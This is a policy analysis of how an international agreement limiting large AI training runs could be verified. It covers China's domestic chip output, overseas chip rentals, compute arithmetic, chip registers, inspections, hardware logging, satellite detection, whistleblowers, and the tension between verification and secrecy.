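A finished AI chip can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center without going through customs. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest producer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Many of them are much slower than Nvidia's, so the expected 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware.

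Two parts of the manufacturing process limit this output. The first is the logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has a lower yield than TSMC, meaning a smaller share of the dies on each wafer work. Yield is worst for large dies because each one is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimeters to about 400 in its latest chip. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei processor, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC.

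China can probably make more chip dies than it can use. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that SMIC's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Huawei dies a year if they made nothing else.

Memory is the tighter limit. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies placed beside the logic die. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories already make in large amounts, and the remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign memory that Chinese buyers stockpiled or smuggled.

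Even the figure of 240,000 is doubtful. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without saying who made it. A treaty monitor could hardly use a component to count chips if specialists can't tell who makes it.

Imports of memory and chipmaking machines give outsiders some idea of what China can produce. But the memory in many of the 2026 chips had arrived two years earlier, and imports will become a weaker guide as Chinese memory makers expand. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, the largest of them, will more than triple the number of wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory between 2026 and 2028.

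In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast from analysts that Chinese-made AI accelerators would supply 90% of China's domestic market (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Recorded chip imports may shrink over the same period. A steep fall could look like restraint in the customs data, even if Chinese companies were simply buying from Huawei. Iraq made a similar switch on a tiny scale when it equipped Al Hakam with fermenters from its own vaccine laboratory.

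### Chips rented abroad

A company can also train a model on chips it doesn't own in another country. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several Chinese examples. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in data centers in Southeast Asia. All of this was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026.

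The chip account lists each chip under the country where it is installed, so none of this computing power appears in China's total. Indonesia's import records can be accurate without showing that the user is in Shanghai.

ChinaTalk estimates rented computing at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents and calls this its most uncertain estimate. It also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of connection delays. That seems too pessimistic, since chips in training mainly exchange data with others in the same data center, and the distance to the customer matters little. Alibaba and ByteDance have evidently done large training runs on rented chips. In some cases, the number of chips is a better reason for doubt. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an advanced model but were far too few to train a new one.

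On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on such rentals, summarized in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026). Suppliers will need a license for any data center that serves companies headquartered in China or certain other countries if it has more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing power, or about 760 H100s. The rule takes effect when the government publishes it in the Federal Register, and data centers that already have such customers then have 90 days to obtain a license.

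McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the rule as closing a loophole. The rule should make large, open rentals much harder, but a customer can still use a shell company registered elsewhere or spread its work over several smaller data centers. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set their threshold ten times lower. That would bring many more harmless customers under scrutiny.

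The rule also now goes beyond trade control, because to apply it a supplier has to know what happens inside the data center after delivery, specifically who is using the chips.

### What the same chips can do

Suppose a monitor overcame all these problems and knew that a company had exactly 50,000 chips in one building. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the peak speed of an H100 in the arithmetic commonly used for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of their peak. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. The total is:

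50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This would be a very large training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs so far above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The company could instead have spent the same 90 days serving customers with a model it already had, and the trade records would be identical.

A violation might also take much less than 90 days. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run on the 50,000 chips would pass that limit in about 14 hours. The chips' owner could serve customers for the rest of the year, and inspectors making an end-use check on any other day would see an ordinary business.

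Many chips could make this switch. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI developers. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. Ownership records are therefore little help in identifying who is training what.

American licenses for H200 sales to China include conditions meant to control how the chips are used. According to Tang and Tran, the seller must identify downstream users and prevent unauthorized remote access. But they judge these conditions very hard to audit once the chips are in China, where the buyer can move them or hide the real user behind a shell company.

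### An invented ledger

An example shows how many chips trade records can miss. Suppose a country starts with no AI chips. It imports 1,000,000 through customs, smugglers bring in 5 percent more, and its own factories make 400,000. Assume for now all the chips are equally fast.

| Source | Chips | Clusters of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded imports | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Smuggled imports | 50,000 | 1 |
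| Domestic production | 400,000 | 8 |

The 450,000 unrecorded chips are enough for nine clusters, each able to carry out the 90-day run above. A perfect customs service would catch all 50,000 smuggled chips but prevent only one of these clusters, because the other 400,000 chips are made domestically.

Retired chips are a smaller problem. If the government said that 5 percent of the recorded imports had burned out and been scrapped, no one could confirm it from trade records, and the missing chips would be enough for another cluster. Iraq similarly said that rioters had destroyed its missing growth media.

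The recorded imports are also enough for 20 clusters, and the ledger does not show what any of them is used for. A more accurate chip count would therefore help with only part of the problem.

Estimates of domestic production could narrow the gap, but not by enough. ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide. Even if the true figure is within that range, ten clusters of 50,000 H100s could go uncounted.

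### Why a fixed number of chips loses its meaning

If negotiators capped the number of chips in each country to avoid questions about use, the cap would soon allow more than they had intended, partly because chips get faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. A cluster of 50,000 average new Nvidia chips would therefore have the computing power of nearly 200,000 H100s. Negotiators could allow for this by counting H100-equivalents instead.

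Better training methods are harder to allow for, because they let developers reach the same performance with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training becomes roughly two to six times more efficient each year, based on a 2024 study. If a model takes 50,000 chips to train today, an equally good one would take 12,500 chips in two years at the low rate and about 1,400 at the high rate. The report's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably used less computation to train it.

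*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress in two ways. It compares models of similar ability to see how much less computation the later ones needed, and it compares models trained with similar amounts of computation to see how much better the later ones are. The second comparison is closer to the situation under a cap, and it shows ability still rising each year when computation stays the same.

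However, the yearly rates may exaggerate how fast a cap would go out of date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain depends on scale. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the adoption of transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save a larger share of the computation in big training runs than in small ones. If that is right, some of the apparent yearly progress came from developers training larger models, and an agreement that stopped this growth would also slow the gains.

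This is a reason to expect a fixed limit to erode more slowly, but not to expect it to hold. Daley warns that efficiency gains could let a training run within the limit produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. He adds that developers can improve a finished model without another training run by giving it more computation when it answers questions. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed limit to keep getting better, so in addition to chips they would restrict some AI research, which customs officers have no way of monitoring.

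### The countries that trade records describe least

Trade records are most complete for countries with no chip industry, because almost all their AI chips must have crossed a border. But these countries are among the least likely to build the most advanced AI on their own.

The United States and China are much more likely to, and both design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google has computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, and that chips Google designed provide nearly 4 million of that. When Google installs these chips in its own data centers, there is no sale to an outside buyer for a monitor to examine.

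TSMC has a count of most of the best American-designed chips, and American customs should record those that enter the United States. But these figures would come from a Taiwanese manufacturer and the government of China's main rival, and China would have to decide whether to believe them. The United States would have even less to go on for Huawei's chips, because SMIC makes them in China for Chinese customers.

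An agreement between the two that monitored only trade would therefore produce detailed records about Malaysia and Brazil but poor ones about its main parties. Export lists would have had much the same weakness against the Soviet Union, because Soviet industry seems to have supplied most of the country's weapons plants.

### Whether Chinese output is too small to matter

A defender of trade monitoring could accept all this but argue that domestic production will stay too small, or its chips too poor, to threaten an agreement. There is good evidence for the claim about quantity. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and that it could stay at around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's production in 2030 would be less than a fifth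 of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Huawei's chips also lag in quality. Its best current chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese developers use it, but Epoch AI judges that it is still years behind Nvidia's.

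These comparisons are very relevant to a race, where the size of the lead counts. Under an agreement that banned large training runs, however, Nvidia's huge output would offer little protection, because the countries that obeyed the ban would not be using their chips for such runs. A cheater would only need enough chips to exceed the limit.

By that test, Chinese production is already large. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips have the slower memory and are better suited to running finished models than to training. Without them, production still comes to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for ten runs like the one in the example, or five if weak software halved the chips' useful speed. The chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would alone match about 120,000 H100s, enough for two such runs at full efficiency or one at half.

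The defender's argument would be stronger if the agreement set a very high limit. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 3.2 million H100s for 90 days, several times Huawei's output in 2026. But the argument fails at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. About 320 H100s or 640 of Huawei's best chips could reach that limit in 90 days. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei makes that many of its chips on an average day in 2026.

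## Checking what AI chips are used for

A government that wants to know what another country's chips are computing can ask the chips' owners, send inspectors or look for clues from outside. Researchers have combined these methods in several proposed AI agreements, three of which are especially detailed. Scher and Thiergart listed ways to locate chips and check training runs. Scher and colleagues wrote the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead, built around their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group centered on Oxford University, asked in 2025 which agreements governments could verify under pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that developers can spread a training run over many small sites at little extra cost, and that some chips do secret military work.

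None of these proposals relies on trade records alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares them with five others and finds that seven of the eight include on-site inspectors. The eighth relies mainly on cryptographic proof of training, limits built into the hardware and advance approval of training runs.

### Declarations and chip counts

Under the draft treaty, each government would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, even within their own borders. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so a government could not explain missing chips by claiming to have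 scrapped them.

This requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart estimated that a register would take less than a year to set up. Finding all the clusters that belong in it would take longer. The draft gives governments 120 days to register all their clusters, but finding the smallest could take them up to two years, according to its appendix.

A register lists only what a government is willing to admit. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can easily show that it has something, but can hardly ever show that it has no secret laboratory or data center. The Biological Weapons Convention's yearly declarations have the same limitation, and nobody has the job of checking them. Declarations are still useful if someone checks them, because they give inspectors specific claims to disprove.

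### Inspectors in the data center

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building, compare serial numbers with the register and see how the machines are connected. Cameras and seals can then show whether any chips leave. The difficulty is getting governments to let the inspectors in, since all of this is possible with existing technology. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites.

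Counting chips does not show what they are computing, so the draft treaty would also require checks on how they are used. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and the inspectors would check that it stayed off.

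The draft could work at declared sites without new inventions, because it is easy to confirm that a machine is off. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar argument. But shutting down these chips could be very disruptive, since many of them run products that millions of people use.

Inspections are also hard to scale up. There are millions of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to examine all of them often and in detail. They would use inspectors mainly to check equipment when a site joins the system, to recheck it after maintenance or when something seems suspicious, and to make random checks.

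The draft treaty allows one government to request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site in another country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same flaw, because a permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation of itself. The draft would let both countries keep gathering their own intelligence, but that would not give them access to the sites.

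### Records from the chips and the network

The parties could have a cluster's equipment record what the cluster does, so that they don't have to rely on people to watch it around the clock. A chip might save occasional snapshots of its memory, which a monitor could compare with the owner's description of the work. A separate device could record the data sent between chips.

At first, the owner could keep the data and provide only a cryptographic commitment, a short string that is computed from a file but does not reveal its contents. If the owner later handed over the file, anyone could recompute the string and confirm that the file had not changed. The owner would therefore have to settle on one account of its work before knowing which parts a monitor would check.

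The new hardware is still some way off. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to existing machines would take one to three years, and that designing more secure chips and replacing enough of the old ones would take two to five. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still thought two to five more years was the best estimate for secure on-chip mechanisms. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered it an open question whether external devices could cover every case in which a chip lacked built-in security.

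Stolen keys have already been a problem for chip location checks, and reports about a chip's work would need at least as much protection. China would also have to trust reports from chips that an American company designed, and the United States would have to trust reports from Huawei's chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

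They therefore prefer simpler devices in the network or elsewhere outside the chip. These would not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work. That seems optimistic for a whole system, and they acknowledge that the version that records network traffic needs more research.

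### Re-running part of the work

An owner might keep a detailed but false log. Monitors could test the log by picking some of the recorded work at random, running it again on other machines and comparing the results. This is especially useful because it tests a claim about what the chips did.

Scher and Thiergart describe the wider approach as a kind of accounting. The owner explains how it used its chips hour by hour, and the monitor asks whether the hours left unexplained would be enough for a violation. The answer depends very much on the limit. The cluster of 50,000 chips in the earlier example has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours:

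694,000 / 108,000,000 ≈ 0.6 percent

The owner would have to account for more than 99 percent of the cluster's time to rule out a single forbidden run. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a forbidden run would use about 64 percent of the time, so the owner would only have to account for a little over a third.

Random checks make the lower limit easier to enforce than it sounds. Suppose the log divides the 90 days of work into 10,000 equal pieces, and 64 of them are false entries that hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the monitor re-runs 100 pieces, it has about a 47 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. If it re-runs 500, the chance rises to about 96 percent. This assumes that re-running a false entry always exposes it and that the owner cannot guess which pieces the monitor will choose. To re-run 500 pieces without falling behind, the monitor would need roughly 2,500 chips of its own for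 this one cluster.

The monitor would also need a place to run its checks. Neither government would want to copy its companies' code and data into the other's computers. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, which both sides would build and guard together, and where neither could see the other's data. Only the result of each check would leave the building. Nobody has built such a center, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it might take years of cooperation, because both governments would need confidence that no supplier had put a hidden flaw in the equipment.

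### Satellites and electricity

Governments can already use satellites and power data without permission from the country under suspicion. These show where a large data center is and roughly how big it is, but not what its chips are computing. Their main use in an AI agreement would be to find sites missing from the register.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, data centers become harder to tell apart from other buildings. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, similar to what 5,500 American homes use, and they doubt that power data would expose a site of that size. They estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster of chips two years newer would need about 39 percent as much electricity for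 the same computing power.

Scher and colleagues estimate how useful different methods would be to foreign monitors looking for clusters of each size. Their times for a forbidden run are based on faster, lower-precision arithmetic than the example above uses.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Power data | Sales and supply records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
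| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

A cluster of 100 chips could thus complete a forbidden run in four months while being too small for satellites to find. Larger clusters are easier to find but can finish sooner. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish in about a day, possibly before anyone had agreed on a challenge inspection. Daley warns that detecting a run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information about what happened, but too late to serve as a warning.

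Public researchers have located only a small part of the world's AI hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI identified facilities with about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could attribute 15.7 million chips to particular companies, often without knowing which buildings they were in. About 1.1 million more had Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites, so an intelligence agency would probably do better. But the unknown owners may have hundreds of thousands of chips or more, which leaves a lot of room for secret clusters.

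An unusual power reading is also only a reason to look more closely. Satellites can find aluminum smelters, but smelters and data centers use comparable amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter in a country to make sure none is secretly a data center.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Defectors revealed much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat, so insiders would probably also be an important source of information under an AI agreement. An engineer may know about an undeclared data center, or know that the stated purpose of a training run is false. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful to foreign monitors for clusters of every size down to 16 chips.

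Their draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and might also let them track where researchers work and place auditors in some organizations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track a large share of them. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, a confidential way to report, and asylum for themselves and their families. Governments could pass such laws now, but would struggle to make them work in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners.

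The draft also allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct. A scientist with an official in the room would have good reason to repeat the official story. Harack and colleagues add that a government could keep people who know about a violation away from interviewers, or hire only people it trusts. They recommend interviews as a supplement to other methods. The Soviet case supports their caution, because the weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and ran for more than 15 years before Pasechnik defected.

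Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect governments to sign such a treaty only once many people fear advanced AI. Engineers might then feel a duty to report a secret project. This is plausible, but Soviet scientists believed they were defending their country from an American program, and a government could tell its AI researchers something similar.

### Tracking chips without entering buildings

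Trade and supply records are important in all three proposals. Scher and Thiergart think monitors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory rather than count on finding secret data centers, for three reasons. A state could probably hide sites with a few thousand chips each and use them together. Most data centers do not contain AI chips, so inspecting all of them would waste effort and might expose sensitive government computers. And chip production depends on a few factories that monitors could watch.

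Scher and colleagues point out that even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through normal suppliers at some point. They suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of sales records. But they reject tracking only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because a cheat's ability to break the agreement depends on how many unmonitored chips it has, not on their share of the world's total.

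Harack and colleagues also argue that if a country has a known number of chips and can account for the work of nearly all of them, it has few left for secret work. Secret chip production would make this calculation unreliable. They add that a count alone shows little about how the chips are used.

Under the draft treaty, supply-chain tracking would go well beyond customs paperwork. Monitors would follow the production of memory and processors, then packaging, testing, sale and installation. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. For China, this would mean foreign monitoring at SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips. Such monitoring is a form of activity verification, and the Chinese government would have to agree to it. Without it, the parties would again have to estimate Chinese production from outside.

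Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, would also need a special arrangement because few governments recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues see a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine which kind of monitoring would fail first if dangerous models came to need less computing. They expect finding hidden sites to become impossible first, because small clusters resemble ordinary equipment in ordinary buildings. They expect tracking of new chips and monitoring of declared sites to keep working, although at greater cost. If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, monitors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. However, the study deliberately leaves out legal,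 commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the most likely to keep monitors out of factories.

Most of the eight proposals they compare list many ways to monitor declared sites, but two of the eight include no way to find hidden ones. A 2024 proposal by Akash Wasil and colleagues is among the broader ones, combining visits to chip factories and data centers with satellite surveillance, financial intelligence and whistleblower protection.

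### What inspectors would also learn

The most serious objection to activity verification comes from Coe and Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to prove compliance also reveals secrets. They use this to explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement is possible only if one side can safely give enough access to satisfy the other. Sometimes no level of access is both safe and sufficient, even though both governments want an agreement.

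Iraq shows that this fear can be genuine. Harack and colleagues cite research by Gregory Koblentz suggesting that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he worried that they would learn how his security services protected him, and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime. Obstruction was therefore not always a sign of hidden weapons, but inspectors could not easily know that.

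To check the size of a training run in a data center, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how they are used and what work they are doing. According to Daley, the answers could also reveal how fast a country can gather computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support its security services, and how a leading company organizes its most valuable process. A rival could use some of this information to plan an attack and some of it to catch up.

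Daley also thinks better technology can make agreement harder. AI can help a monitor spot a suspicious training run, but it can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless. Even regular reports that a laboratory is complying could reveal how often it runs experiments. A government also has to consider what future software might find in records it hands over today. If it provides less data for that reason, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first government even more worried.

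The problem is less severe when the rival already knows the secrets. If American intelligence has a complete picture of a Chinese data center, a visit reveals little more. The problem also depends on what inspectors ask to see. According to Harack and colleagues, a person walking through a data center would mostly notice the layout, the equipment and the connections, which are what an inspector should check. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections at much more sensitive missile sites under a 1987 treaty.

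This is a good answer for inspectors who only count chips, but it does not help much with the draft treaty's requirement for all the code and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The draft would restrict copying and require a log of who looked at what, but an expert who has read the code can remember the important ideas.

### Missiles, biology and data centers

Vaynman and Volpe's two variables, distinguishability and integration, help explain why this tradeoff is worse for some technologies. Missiles in silos are at the easier end and biology is at the harder end. Daley places AI computing between them. It looks more like missiles if a monitor only needs to locate the large clusters, but more like biology if the monitor needs to determine what they are used to train.

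Vaynman and Volpe's theory also doesn't quite match most AI proposals. Their first variable concerns the distinction between military and civilian use, but a limit on training would apply to both. A monitor would need to distinguish training from other computing and large runs from small ones, but not whether a run of 10²⁶ FLOP was for the army or for a chatbot. That may be easier than telling military from civilian use, because nobody would have to judge the owner's intentions, as they do under the Biological Weapons Convention.

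Governments can also make a technology's different uses easier to tell apart. Scher and Thiergart describe a promising way to do this with AI chips. Large training runs require chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot only needs to send out short answers. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow connections to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but would be inefficient for a large training run. This would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The method might stop working if developers found ways to train with much less data passing between chips, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on such techniques.

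Governments can reduce integration by keeping AI chips away from advanced military hardware, as Harack and colleagues advise, so that inspectors who visit one do not see the other. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, set a precedent by prohibiting the parties from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. Separate buildings are easy to arrange before construction but expensive afterward. Armies also increasingly want AI for their own work, which makes separation harder.

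### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Negotiators have long used managed access to protect secrets during inspections. The host might cover sensitive equipment, close certain rooms, or let inspectors weigh and measure an object without looking inside. The 1987 missile treaty let inspectors at some former missile factories check vehicles large enough to carry a missile, without giving them free access to the rest of the factory. In a data center, the host could let inspectors see the machines and cables but keep them away from the screens.

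Managed access works best when the secret and the evidence are in different places. For a military data center, the location may be secret, because an enemy could bomb the building. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the center's chips in sealed, movable containers with monitoring equipment inside. Foreign officials could then know what the chips were doing without knowing where they were. This is an idea for future research, and it would conflict with any rule requiring that inspectors can reach every cluster.

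Cryptography might keep the work itself secret from monitors. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which monitors would receive only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run stayed under the limit. Some leading AI chips already have features that keep data secret from the machine's operator. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules for computing in data centers, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They also criticize earlier work, including Vaynman and Volpe's, for calling AI agreements politically infeasible without considering these methods.

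That criticism is fair, but the methods have not been tested against a hostile government. Daley reports that recent research measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. The research did not show that a whole system could resist such a government, and Daley regards that claim as conjecture. The security features in current chips may also have weaknesses that a skilled intelligence agency could exploit.

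Even flawless cryptography would cover only the chips connected to the system. It could prove that 50,000 declared chips had been used within the rules, but it would not detect another 1,000 in an unregistered building. The parties would still need inspectors to check that the monitoring equipment was genuine, and some other way to look for hidden sites.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept, a decision no technical method can make. During the nuclear test ban talks, scientists realized that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, but it was unclear how well a cheat could use this. Daley recounts that opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argued that any remaining risk was unacceptable. An AI treaty would face similar arguments, some of them correct. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on the kinds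 of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty while keeping the methods secret.

### Comparisons with the biological treaty

Researchers who study AI agreements have drawn different lessons from biology. Harack and colleagues think the Biological Weapons Convention could do without inspections partly because the great powers did not expect secret violations to threaten their security. Those governments had nuclear weapons and thought biological weapons were of limited military use. Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon supports this reading. By contrast, governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after settling how to verify compliance, which took decades.

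A government that believes advanced AI could decide a war or transform its economy will worry much more about cheating than the biological treaty's members did. On this view, the treaty is a poor model for AI because its members had less to lose. The Soviet program makes it look like an even worse model, since it disproved the judgment that nobody would bother with biological weapons.

Daley finds the comparison useful for thinking about access and secrecy but warns against taking it further. Some Cold War agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A country that expects to win the AI race permanently may see no reason to accept any monitoring, however well the monitoring protects its secrets. The weaker country would have more to gain from an agreement.

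Chips are easier to monitor than germs in one respect, because they do not multiply. Monitors can account for chip-hours at a declared site, but only if they can enter the site and trust its records.

### The case for starting with trade

The three proposals contain much of the case for starting with trade records, though none recommends stopping there. Exporting countries can track chips under their own laws while talks about inspections drag on. Inspectors may later have to look for any chips that these countries fail to track now. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to begin tracking chips and the supply chain early. Harack and colleagues put more tracking of chips and chipmaking equipment first on their list of cooperative steps.

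The draft treaty comes with a hypothetical path that also begins modestly. In the first stage, the United States and China would monitor AI hardware and make limited declarations. In the second, they would tell each other about their data centers and give notice of large training runs. They would wait until the third to negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking chip use. Scher and colleagues offer this path because no government currently has the political will for the full treaty.

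Partial agreements have some historical support. The 1963 nuclear test ban didn't cover underground explosions, but it ended American and Soviet testing in the atmosphere. If governments had waited for a complete ban, they might have kept releasing fallout for years.

A partial agreement can also become permanent. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors more than half a century after its signing, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons underground for more than 25 years after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. A slow start would also give cheaters time to hide chips, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is a risk of their plan to register the largest clusters first.

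The 1963 treaty was useful partly because it banned only what the parties could detect. A trade-only AI agreement could do the same by limiting its promises to trade. For example, the United States and China might agree not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. Customs and supplier records would be good evidence of whether they kept that promise, although smugglers would still get some chips through. If the agreement also banned large training runs, those records would show very little about whether either country was obeying that ban.

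Governments could also use the early years to test the harder methods together. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests before governments used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for a project of that length, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially and include chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists.
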